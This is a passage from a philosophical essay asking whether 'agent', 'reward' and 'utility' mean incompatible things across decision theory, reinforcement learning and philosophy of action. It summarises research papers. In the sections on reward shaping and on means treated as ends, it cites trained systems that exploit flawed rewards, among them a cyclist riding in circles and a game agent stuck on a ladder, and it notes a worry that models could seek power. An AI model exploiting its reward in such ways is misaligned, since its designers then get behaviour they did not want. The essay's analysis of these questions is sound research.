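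If the astronomers stopped using the word "planet", they could still ask whether Mars goes round the Sun and whether the Earth moves. Kuhn at first resisted even this. In 1962 he wrote that part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth" was a fixed position, so they were not simply wrong to call him mad. But in a late note, which McDowell quotes, he allowed that one can trace the individual bodies, including the Earth, through the Copernican revolution, and that only the kind "planet" can't be traced this way. If so, the two sides could state most of their disagreement in words they shared.

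Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could also test some of their disagreements. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so an observer should never see it almost fully lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This was strong evidence against Ptolemy, but it did not prove Copernicus right, because Tycho Brahe had proposed a system in which Venus circles the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. An astronomer could accept the evidence against Ptolemy without first deciding what to call a planet.

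## "Agent": chooser, policy or bearer of intentions

Astronomers can check whether two uses of "planet" match by comparing short lists of the bodies each one covers. Nobody keeps a list of agents, so comparing uses of "agent" means starting with the definitions and applying them to particular systems.

### Who or what counts as an agent

For a decision theorist, an agent is anything that has preferences and chooses among options. Ann, who preferred a certain $40 to a coin toss for $100, is an agent, and so is a company that sets its prices to maximise profit. It doesn't matter what the chooser is made of or what goes on inside it. Decision theorists usually assume there is an agent with certain options and ask what it should choose, so their definition is less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar machine contains an agent.

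In reinforcement learning, the agent is the part of the loop that receives observations and outputs actions, and everything else is the environment. A program that always moves left can be an agent in this sense, even if it performs badly. Sutton and Barto's agent also has goals and learns from experience, but researchers routinely apply the word to a trained policy that has stopped learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for concentrating on modelling environments and neglecting agents, which may be why nobody has had to resolve this inconsistency.

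Philosophers of action usually use "agent" to mean a being that acts for reasons. Most of their accounts treat this as a hallmark of agency, according to *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons*. Stephen Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, explains that a person who acts for a reason needn't have it at the front of their mind, but characteristically feels that the action is reasonable and knows that they could explain it if they had to. Anscombe's man at the pump could explain why he is pumping, but a sleeper who knocks over a lamp could not explain doing so. Some philosophers also recognise more modest forms of agency that a simple organism might have.

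Software companies use "agent" in a newer sense. A program gives a language model a task and a description of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a request to use one, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and this repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes two definitions from 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserved the word for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which sells software for building such systems, applied it to any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. A system in which a model only decides whether an email goes to sales or to support is an agent by LangChain's definition but probably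 not by Anthropic's.

Bent traces the use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper on the "actor model" of computing. By 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were already warning that the word might become a "noise term". Bent thinks this has now happened, and cites two papers from the same recent conference. In one, the agents are language models linked together to make medical decisions, while in the other they are systems that learn to play hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning. Bent worries that benchmarks for "agents" measure different things under one name, and that policymakers will adopt whichever definition they come across.

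Bent's remedy is a set of minimum requirements for agents. A system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state across interactions. Simple chatbots and image classifiers fail, a robot vacuum cleaner passes, and a language model with tools passes or fails depending on how its developers built it. Bent then grades the passing systems on five scales, such as autonomy and learning.

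The complaint about ambiguity is fair, but Bent's main examples are of people who define the word differently, and Kuhn's comparison with map grids shows that little follows from differing definitions. The proposed definition would also exclude much of what other researchers study. Bent rules out purely reactive systems, so a game-playing network without memory would no longer count as an agent. Bent also wants agents to have goals that adapt to circumstances instead of fixed targets for optimization. Read literally, this might exclude Ann, because her utility function never changes.

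### From the intentional stance to a calculation

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works out what the currents in its circuits will do. From the design stance, one assumes that the program works as designed. A human opponent has time only for the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a player that wants to win and working out its best move.

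This leaves open whether the computer really wants anything. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective matter inside a person about which others can make good guesses. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett wanted something of both views. He thought that the patterns in behaviour are real, but that people can see them only if they take the intentional stance.

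An obvious worry is that anyone can take the stance towards anything. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggested restricting it to cases where it groups behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. "It wants food" therefore brings together facts that a physiologist would have to explain separately. A thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

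Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced this judgement with a calculation. They considered a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and compared two ways of describing it. A description of it as a device gives a rule that leads directly from what the system has just met to what it does next. A description of it as an agent gives a goal and supposes that the system pursues the goal well, apart from occasional mistakes. Write $M_d$ for the probability that all the device descriptions together, suitably weighted, give to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ for the same quantity for the agent descriptions. If an observer thinks at the outset that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

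$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves about a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. The device rules depended only on the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, which still allows more than $10^{14}$ different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions fit overwhelmingly better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path about 940 times the probability that the device descriptions did. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. When it moved at random, neither kind of description fit well, and the probability that it was a device was 0.92.

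Orseau and colleagues also discussed three of Dennett's examples informally. They classed a falling stone as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. They considered a thermostat borderline, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their example of a game-playing computer was the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network maps a board position to a move without looking ahead. They thought the case for taking the intentional stance towards it was strong, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

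Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out. The results also depend on which goals and rules the observer considers, so a longer list of goals could have made the triangle that ran in circles look purposeful. They accept this, calling the probability subjective and their definition relative.

### What happens when the world changes

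Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that a test based only on what a system actually does may count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, though nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water. They added that the test fails when a system makes a single either-or choice, because no goal is a shorter description than the choice itself. They proposed calling a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a company that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices.

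Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

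and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter who did not know that the mouse was an agent could find out as follows.

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. For each, also list the mechanism that determines it: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, over enough trials for the mouse to learn about the change, and see which other mechanisms respond. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts to choose left. It also does this if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose.
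3. Find out what the mouse is responding for by cutting connections. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops caring about the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. It cares about the cheese even though nothing further depends on the cheese. And if its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting.
4. Label the choice a decision and the cheese a utility. If there are several decisions and utilities, assign the ones linked in this way to the same agent.

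Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under certain assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every version of the experiment, though real mice do not. Another excludes agents that share a utility. If a robot wants exactly what its owner wants, the procedure treats the two as a single agent.

By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Kenton and colleagues hold that the process of reinforcement learning is an agent but that the policy it produces generally is not, because nothing changes the policy after training. AlphaGo's policy network isn't an agent by this standard, because it would keep choosing moves that surround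 more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Two attempts to make Dennett's idea precise, both largely from DeepMind, therefore give different results for the same sort of network.

*Discovering Agents* also contains something like the translation manual Quine's radical translator wanted. Kenton and colleagues show that, if their assumptions hold, one can convert a diagram of decisions and utilities into a diagram of causes and responses and back again without losing anything. Starting with a causal diagram is less reliable, because the diagram may include responses that have no place in the decision-theoretic one. Kuhn could reply that the same people defined both sets of terms, so they didn't have to translate any words already in use. Still, they showed that purely causal terms can express much of what a decision theorist means by "agent".

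### Does agency depend on a frame?

Kenton and colleagues warn that what they count as an agent depends on which variables the experimenter lists. Their example is a learning system made of an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. With one set of variables, an accurate description has two agents, because the actor's goal is to choose the actions the critic rates highest and the critic's goal is to make correct estimates. With a coarser set, a description with a single agent whose goal is reward is also accurate.

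Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that judging whether a system meets any one of these conditions requires a further choice, which they call part of a reference frame.

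They use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick to show that boundaries vary, since for some purposes the stick is part of the person. On the source of action, they rely on the admission by Kenton and colleagues. For goals, they consider a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°. One can say that its goal is 20°, or even that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock, so some further principle has to exclude the silly goals. A fixed policy adapts if adapting means acting differently in different situations, but not if it means changing how one acts in the same situation.

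These arguments seem right, though Abel and colleagues offer no formal proof and describe their case as purely philosophical. Their claim that the choices are "arbitrary" is harder to defend, because treating the rock as a persuader predicts nothing that geology doesn't, and they themselves suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) makes a similar but more mathematical argument. It treats the stance as optional, accepts that there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can in principle tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

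If agency depends on a frame of reference, as motion does, incommensurability would be less likely. A passenger sitting in a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and physicists can agree on both once they specify the frame. Two researchers who disagree about whether a network is an agent could likewise each state their frame, then see whether they still disagree.

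### The detective and the suspect

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks the field's use of "agent" has misled people, including him. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* (2023), he asks readers to call a trained network a policy until they know how it works. If someone discovers that the network plans towards a goal it represents internally, such as the number of diamonds it expects there to be, Turner is happy to call that "agentic". He compares calling it an agent before checking to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal".

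Turner says the word leads people to assume, without argument, that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and that other training methods don't. He accepted this throughout his doctorate. But researchers were already calling policies agents in 1995, long before the era of deep learning, so the name can't have come from a discovery that reinforcement learning makes large networks plan. The assumption could also be dangerous. Someone who believes that only reinforcement learning creates agents may conclude that a model trained just to predict text must be safe, but Turner thinks such a model could seek power.

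Leaving the name aside, Turner found some evidence, most of which he considered weak. People use reinforcement learning for games and robots, which seem to call for autonomous action. It can reinforce behaviour that nobody could have demonstrated, like the simulated robot's backflip, but that may only be a way to give feedback in more situations. Brains seem to do something like reinforcement learning, and some people are agents some of the time. On balance, he leaned towards thinking that reinforcement learning combines a network's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but he called this an empirical guess.

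Readers of his post added arguments on both sides. One pointed out that a model trained to predict text is corrected on every fragment of a word, whereas a reinforcement learner may get a single reward after a long series of actions. The reinforcement learner therefore has more freedom in how it reaches the reward, and is more likely to acquire general goals that help it do so. Another mentioned direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's preferences between answers without the usual reinforcement learning step. Because both methods aim at the same optimum, they may well have similar effects on the model, in which case we can infer little from the name of the method.

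In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin defends the usage that Turner dislikes. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, on examples with the right answers attached, are not. Both learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which satisfies the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. For example, a network that learns chess by copying a master's moves is corrected towards those moves whether or not they win, whereas a reinforcement learner may come to sacrifice its queen because games in which it did so ended well.

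In later work Butlin concluded that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. On this view, a chess program that rejects a move because its search shows that the move would lose a rook has something like a reason. The program need not feel that the move is unreasonable or be able to explain itself, as Butterfill's agent could, so philosophers who insist on those abilities will remain unconvinced.

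The apparent contradiction between Butlin and Turner comes mostly from their different standards. Butlin requires much less of an agent in the minimal sense than Turner does of anything "agentic". A network that training has shaped by the results of its chess games, and that reacts to each position without looking ahead, can be an agent for Butlin without being agentic for Turner, yet neither would be surprised by anything the other believes about it.

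Other writers use "agent" in more than the minimal sense. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Sripada treats reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems, then asks whether such an agent could deserve praise, blame or punishment. The question is reasonable, but nobody would ask it about something just because it occupies the agent's position in a diagram.

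### Five systems

The table applies the definitions to five systems. The chess program searches ahead, while the policy network, like AlphaGo's, reacts to each position and no longer learns. The "Bayesian test" is the method of *Agents and Devices*, and the "causal test" is that of *Discovering Agents*. Both papers give their own tests' verdicts on the thermostat and on trained policies, and *Discovering Agents* also gives one on the company. The remaining entries are judgements about how the definitions apply.

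| System | Decision theory | Reinforcement learning | Philosophy of action | Product sense | Bayesian test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only as a limiting case | Yes, at one end of a loop | No | No | On a knife edge | No, but yes with its designers |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Probably yes | Yes, if its search uses the changed rules |
| Company | Yes | Yes, if someone specifies its inputs and outputs | Disputed | No | Probably yes | Yes |
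| Trained policy network | If its choices fit a utility function | Yes, in common usage | At most minimally | No | Yes | Generally no |
| Language model with tools | If its choices fit a utility function | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Untested | Possibly |

A language model, the last entry in the table, may pass the causal test even though its parameters, like those of any other trained policy, are normally fixed while it works. Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to test because one can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. The same is true of a language model. If an experimenter tells it that the command for deleting files now only archives them, it may well start to use different commands. It would then pass the test, at least for changes that it can read about and understand.

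### Putting the four questions to "agent"

Some of the classes only partly overlap. AlphaGo's policy network passes the Bayesian test and fails the causal one, while an animal with a single either-or choice can pass the causal test but provide no usable evidence for the Bayesian one. A creature that finds food in a complicated maze, and learns a new route when the food moves, should pass both. Decision theory and the philosophy of action also classify some cases differently. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea may have a reason for each choice, but no utility function can represent all three preferences. A company can maximise profit even if only its employees have reasons.

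Kuhn's principle applies only to kinds that contrast, so overlap alone is not enough. The sense of "agent" used in reinforcement learning hardly contrasts with anything in the table. It names a position that almost any system can fill, as "defendant" does in a trial. To extend Turner's comparison, a defendant may or may not be a criminal, and a lawyer can use both words without being committed to contradictory expectations about the accused. The answer to the first question is therefore yes for some pairs of definitions, but those pairs don't produce the clash of expectations that made "planet" difficult.

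Whether the traditions compete depends on what they are discussing. A decision theorist who proves a theorem about ideal choosers makes no claim about AlphaGo, and a company that advertises an "agent" for booking flights isn't contradicting Anscombe. But alignment researchers do make rival claims about trained networks. They can settle one such dispute by changing the rules of Go so that winning requires less territory. Someone who says that the Go network wants to win may expect it to change its play, while someone who regards it as a fixed set of reactions expects it to carry on as before.

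On the third question, some researchers have already tried a new vocabulary. Turner reported that he wrote "policy" instead of "agent" for a month and had no trouble being understood, though that is only his own impression. Bent uses "agenticness" for the properties of AI systems, to keep them distinct from the philosophers' "agency". Readers of Turner's post found two places where his substitution goes wrong. Several agents in a game can run copies of one policy, so "policy" can't replace "agent" there. And in DeepMind's AlphaZero, "policy network" already names one component of a larger system that also searches ahead, so calling the whole system a policy is confusing. Another reader answered that Sutton and Barto's definition allows a policy to include a search. An extra word or two, such as "copy" or "whole system", would fix both problems.

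A defender of Kuhn has a better objection, which is that the meaning of "agent" is tied to the meanings of other words. In reinforcement learning an "action" is any output of the agent, including a random one, whereas for a philosopher it is something done intentionally. If we use subscripts to separate the senses of "agent", we therefore need them for "action" too, and perhaps for "choice" and "decision". But we can add all these subscripts without contradiction. A robot's random twitch can be an action in one sense and not in the other, and both sides will still expect the same movement. By contrast, a Ptolemaic astronomer who added the Copernican "planet" to his vocabulary had to expect Mars to circle both the Earth and the Sun.

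If everyone gave up "agent" and its near-synonyms, alignment researchers could still disagree about whether training with rewards makes a network more likely to plan than training on prediction does, and about which networks change their behaviour when their actions have new consequences. Experiments bear on both questions. Philosophers would still disagree about whether a system can really have beliefs and wants, or whether describing it that way is just useful for predicting it. That dispute is much older than alignment research and divides philosophers from one another, so it is poor evidence of a barrier between their tradition and the other two.

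The differences over "agent" therefore come from the word's several meanings and from a factual disagreement about what happens inside trained networks. Decision theorists who study ideal choosers and companies that sell agents are mostly talking about different things. None of the pairs of definitions compared here meets the conditions for taxonomic incommensurability, because the overlap between the classes they define doesn't force anyone to expect two incompatible things of the same system.

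## "Reward" and "utility": a training signal and a measure of preference

In decision theory, an agent has a utility function that measures its preferences, while in reinforcement learning it receives rewards as a training signal. Adding 1 to every utility can have a different effect from adding 1 to every reward. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers, higher is better for both, and both fields talk about maximizing their expected value. Some recent papers treat them as the same thing.

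### Where the numbers come from

To find Ann's utility for a guaranteed $40, a decision theorist could offer her a choice between the $40 and a lottery that pays $100 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, and vary $p$ until she didn't care which she got. If that happens at $p = 0.6$, her utility for $40 is 0.6 on a scale where nothing is 0 and $100 is 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

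- Completeness: given any two lotteries, Ann prefers one or is indifferent. She may like apples and bananas equally, but she can't have no view.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that yields an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that yields a banana or chocolate.
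- Continuity: if the banana comes between the other two in her ranking, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

Ann's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a function $U$ whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when she prefers the first. If $a$ is positive, $aU + b$ describes the same preferences as $U$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, so a utility of zero means nothing by itself. Calling Ann an expected utility maximizer means only that her preferences fit the axioms. She needn't have these numbers in her head or try to increase them.

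*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes its subject as learning what to do to maximize a numerical reward signal. The signal comes from a rule the designer writes or from a second model, so training can begin without anyone knowing what the policy prefers.

The word came from the psychology of learning, where a reward is usually a thing or event that an animal will work for. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside, and found that over repeated trials they got faster at working the latch. Food is hardly a reward to a cat that has just eaten. Psychologists use this effect in "reward devaluation" experiments, in which something stops being rewarding. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of water that an experimenter moves to a new place in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, psychologists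 take this as evidence that the water was its goal and that it was not just following a habit. In Sutton and Barto's sense, a reward of 1 remains a reward whether or not the learner values it. Rewards in this sense can also be negative, which a psychologist would call punishments.

### Can rewards express every goal?

In 2004, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. If the hypothesis is true and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Abel and colleagues count the hypothesis as one of the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

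Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found exceptions in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagined that Alice has a task in mind and must choose rewards that will make Bob, a learner who maximizes reward, carry it out. She may use only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on what happened earlier. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole runs. They proved that each kind includes tasks for which no Markov reward function works.

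The reason is easy to see in a small example of the same form as one of theirs. A robot passes through two rooms, and in each it can switch the light on or leave it off. Its task is to light exactly one room. Let Alice pay $x_1$ for lighting the first room and $x_0$ for leaving it dark, and $y_1$ and $y_0$ likewise in the second. The two acceptable policies have returns of $x_1 + y_0$ and $x_0 + y_1$, and the two unacceptable ones have returns of $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_0 + y_0$. But

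$$(x_1 + y_0) + (x_0 + y_1) = (x_1 + y_1) + (x_0 + y_0),$$

so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever Alice pays. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is also impossible if the state records only the robot's position.

Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. These failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

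Bowling and colleagues then asked exactly which goals Markov rewards can express. They treated a goal as a set of preferences among histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a utility for every history. One can then always define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, preferences must also meet a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Suppose the same step $t$ comes before each of two possible futures. The axiom requires that this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the step but not on the futures. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only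 if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$, and the empty history has a utility of 0.

The robot's task breaks the fifth axiom. After lighting the first room it should leave the second dark, and after leaving the first dark it should light the second. The first step therefore reverses the preference about the second, which multiplying by a factor of zero or more can't do. A decision theorist can still represent the task, because a utility of 1 for lighting exactly one room and 0 for anything else satisfies the other four axioms. A Markov reward can express it too if the designer lets the state record whether the first light is on. So in this case utilities can express more than Markov rewards only because the designer left that information out of the state.

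Some other goals cannot be expressed as utilities either. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize its earnings while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10, and plan B earns 8 and uses 12, so the firm must choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides between the chosen plan and a quiet day that earns 3 and uses 4. With A the firm earns 4 on average and uses 7, and with B it earns 5.5 and uses 8. Both are within the limit, so the firm now chooses B. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues showed that constraints on averages can violate continuity as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the simpler example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only best policy, because if the mixture is optimal, each of the three moves must be optimal too. Expected utility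 has the same limitation, so this example does not distinguish "reward" from "utility".

Later papers change the axioms to fit such goals. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) deals with algorithms that give a learner a bonus for keeping its choices random. It applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the learner's own randomness, and derives rewards and discounts on that basis. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom for the sake of safety. A single number cannot represent the preferences of an agent for which one outcome is so bad that no gain justifies any extra chance of it. Each reward therefore becomes a pair of numbers, and the agent considers the second only when its options tie on the first. Such an agent would give up any benefit to reduce the chance of a disaster by one in a billion.

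### Adding a constant

Suppose a robot can reach a station by a short route, which takes 2 steps and ends with a reward of 10, or by a long one, which takes 5 steps and ends with a reward of 9. The other steps give no reward, and there is no discounting. The robot should take the short route, because its return is 10 and the long route's is 9. Now suppose the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, perhaps to make all the rewards positive. The short route gains 2 and the long one gains 5, so the returns become 12 and 14, and the robot should take the long route.

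A decision theorist who gave the two journeys utilities of 10 and 9 could add 1 to each without changing the choice. He adds his constant once per outcome, whereas the designer adds hers once per step, and the journeys differ in length. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues reflects this difference, since a set of preferences fixes utilities up to a scale and a constant, but fixes rewards up to a scale alone.

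The reversal happens only because the runs differ in length. If every run lasts 5 steps, with the robot on the short route waiting at the station for the last 3, the returns become 15 and 14, and the short route still has the higher return. Adding a constant also leaves the ranking unchanged if the designer cares about the average reward per step over an endless run. A robot that restarts as soon as it arrives would average 5 on the short route and 1.8 on the long one, and adding 1 makes these 6 and 2.8.

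Designers often do want to pay for steps along the way, because a learner that gets nothing until the end may take very long to find the end at all. Adding such payments is called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to do it without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ of

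$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, every run from the same start gains exactly $-\Phi(\text{start})$. This amounts to adding a constant to a utility function, which doesn't change the preferences it represents, except that the constant is added in parts over the run.

In the example, each place's potential can be set to minus the number of steps left to the station, so the start has a potential of −2. Each step of the short route earns a bonus of 1. The first step of the long route leads to a place four steps from the station, so it earns a bonus of −2, and the remaining four steps earn 1 each. The bonuses add 2 to the return of each route, making the returns 12 and 11.

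Bonuses of any other form may change the best behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner who rewards herself whenever she beats yesterday's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for getting slower, her best plan is to alternate between slowing down and improving. Similarly, in 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles.

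Shaping also reveals a part of the meaning of "reward" that "utility" lacks. Abel and colleagues (2021) distinguish two roles of reward, defining the task and leaving "bread crumbs" that help the learner find out how to do it. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping define the same best policies, but one may take far longer to learn from. Utilities don't have this second role, because Ann doesn't learn her preferences from them.

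### Means that look like ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An AI assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied what happens when a reward function confuses means with ends. In reinforcement learning terms, such a function confuses a state's reward with its value, which is the reward one can expect to collect from that state onwards.

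Their example has three states. The "common state" gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave. It leads to an "instrumental goal", which gives a reward of -1 and where the system can stay for any number of steps. The next state is a "terminal goal", which gives a large reward and then returns the system to the common state. Suppose that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and the terminal goal gives a reward of 20. A system that keeps cycling through the states gets a total reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do.

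Now suppose the designer knows that the middle state is a step towards something good and mistakenly gives it a reward of +1 instead of −1. Under the mistaken reward, going round earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. A system that maximizes this reward therefore stays there forever. By the correct rewards it loses 1 at every step, the worst result any policy can have. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward has this effect in their example, provided the terminal goal's reward is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

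Reward learning can produce this mistake without anyone intending it. The method Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip assumes that people who compare two clips prefer the one with more reward in it. But people may also count the reward they expect after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues proved that if they do, and each clip shows a single step, an algorithm with unlimited data learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

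They see a sign of this in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system that Borja Ibarz and colleagues had trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This is suggestive, but the proof that a slight confusion is enough covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for most real cases.

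A careless translator could also make this mistake. Someone who asks for "the utility of being on the ladder" may mean how good it is to be there for its own sake, or how good the prospects are from there. Reinforcement learning calls the first "reward" and the second "value". A decision theorist who assigns utilities only to complete outcomes doesn't need a word for reward, and would call the value the expected utility of being on the ladder. Translating that expected utility as "reward" would produce a system that never gets off the ladder.

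### How far "return" translates "utility"

Students learn both words from equations, so the first of the four questions is about incompatible law-like statements. The two-route example only seems to provide a pair of these. Adding a constant never matters for utilities and sometimes matters for rewards, but the utilities belong to whole journeys and the rewards to single steps. A journey's utility corresponds to its return, and adding the same constant to every return is also harmless.

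A better candidate is the pair "an agent maximizes its expected utility" and "an agent maximizes its expected reward". The first is true by construction of any agent that satisfies the axioms, while the second may be false of a trained network. If a badly trained robot keeps taking the long route, its designer will say that it has failed to maximize its reward, but a decision theorist may conclude that it gives the long route a higher utility. This resembles Kuhn's example of the void, where one community treats a statement as a definition and another treats it as a claim to test. But the designer is describing their own preferences, while the decision theorist is describing the robot's. Bowling and colleagues separate these cases explicitly, and both speakers can expect the robot to take the long route again tomorrow, so the answer to the first question is no.

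The traditions hardly compete when decision theorists study consistent choice and machine-learning researchers look for signals that train well. They do compete over the reward hypothesis, which is a claim about all goals. But the researchers who examined it used von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to state exactly when it holds, and readers can follow the proof without giving up either vocabulary.

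That proof is also close to a translation manual, which bears on the third question. If preferences satisfy the five axioms, "the utility of a history" and "its return" refer to the same number once one has chosen a zero and a unit. Shakerinava and colleagues say they use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, after noting that the classical theory covers only final outcomes. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) defines a learned reward model as a utility function over outcomes. That definition suits a language model that gets one score for each finished answer, because adding 1 to every score doesn't change which answers are preferred. Adding 1 for every fragment of a word, however, would favour long answers.

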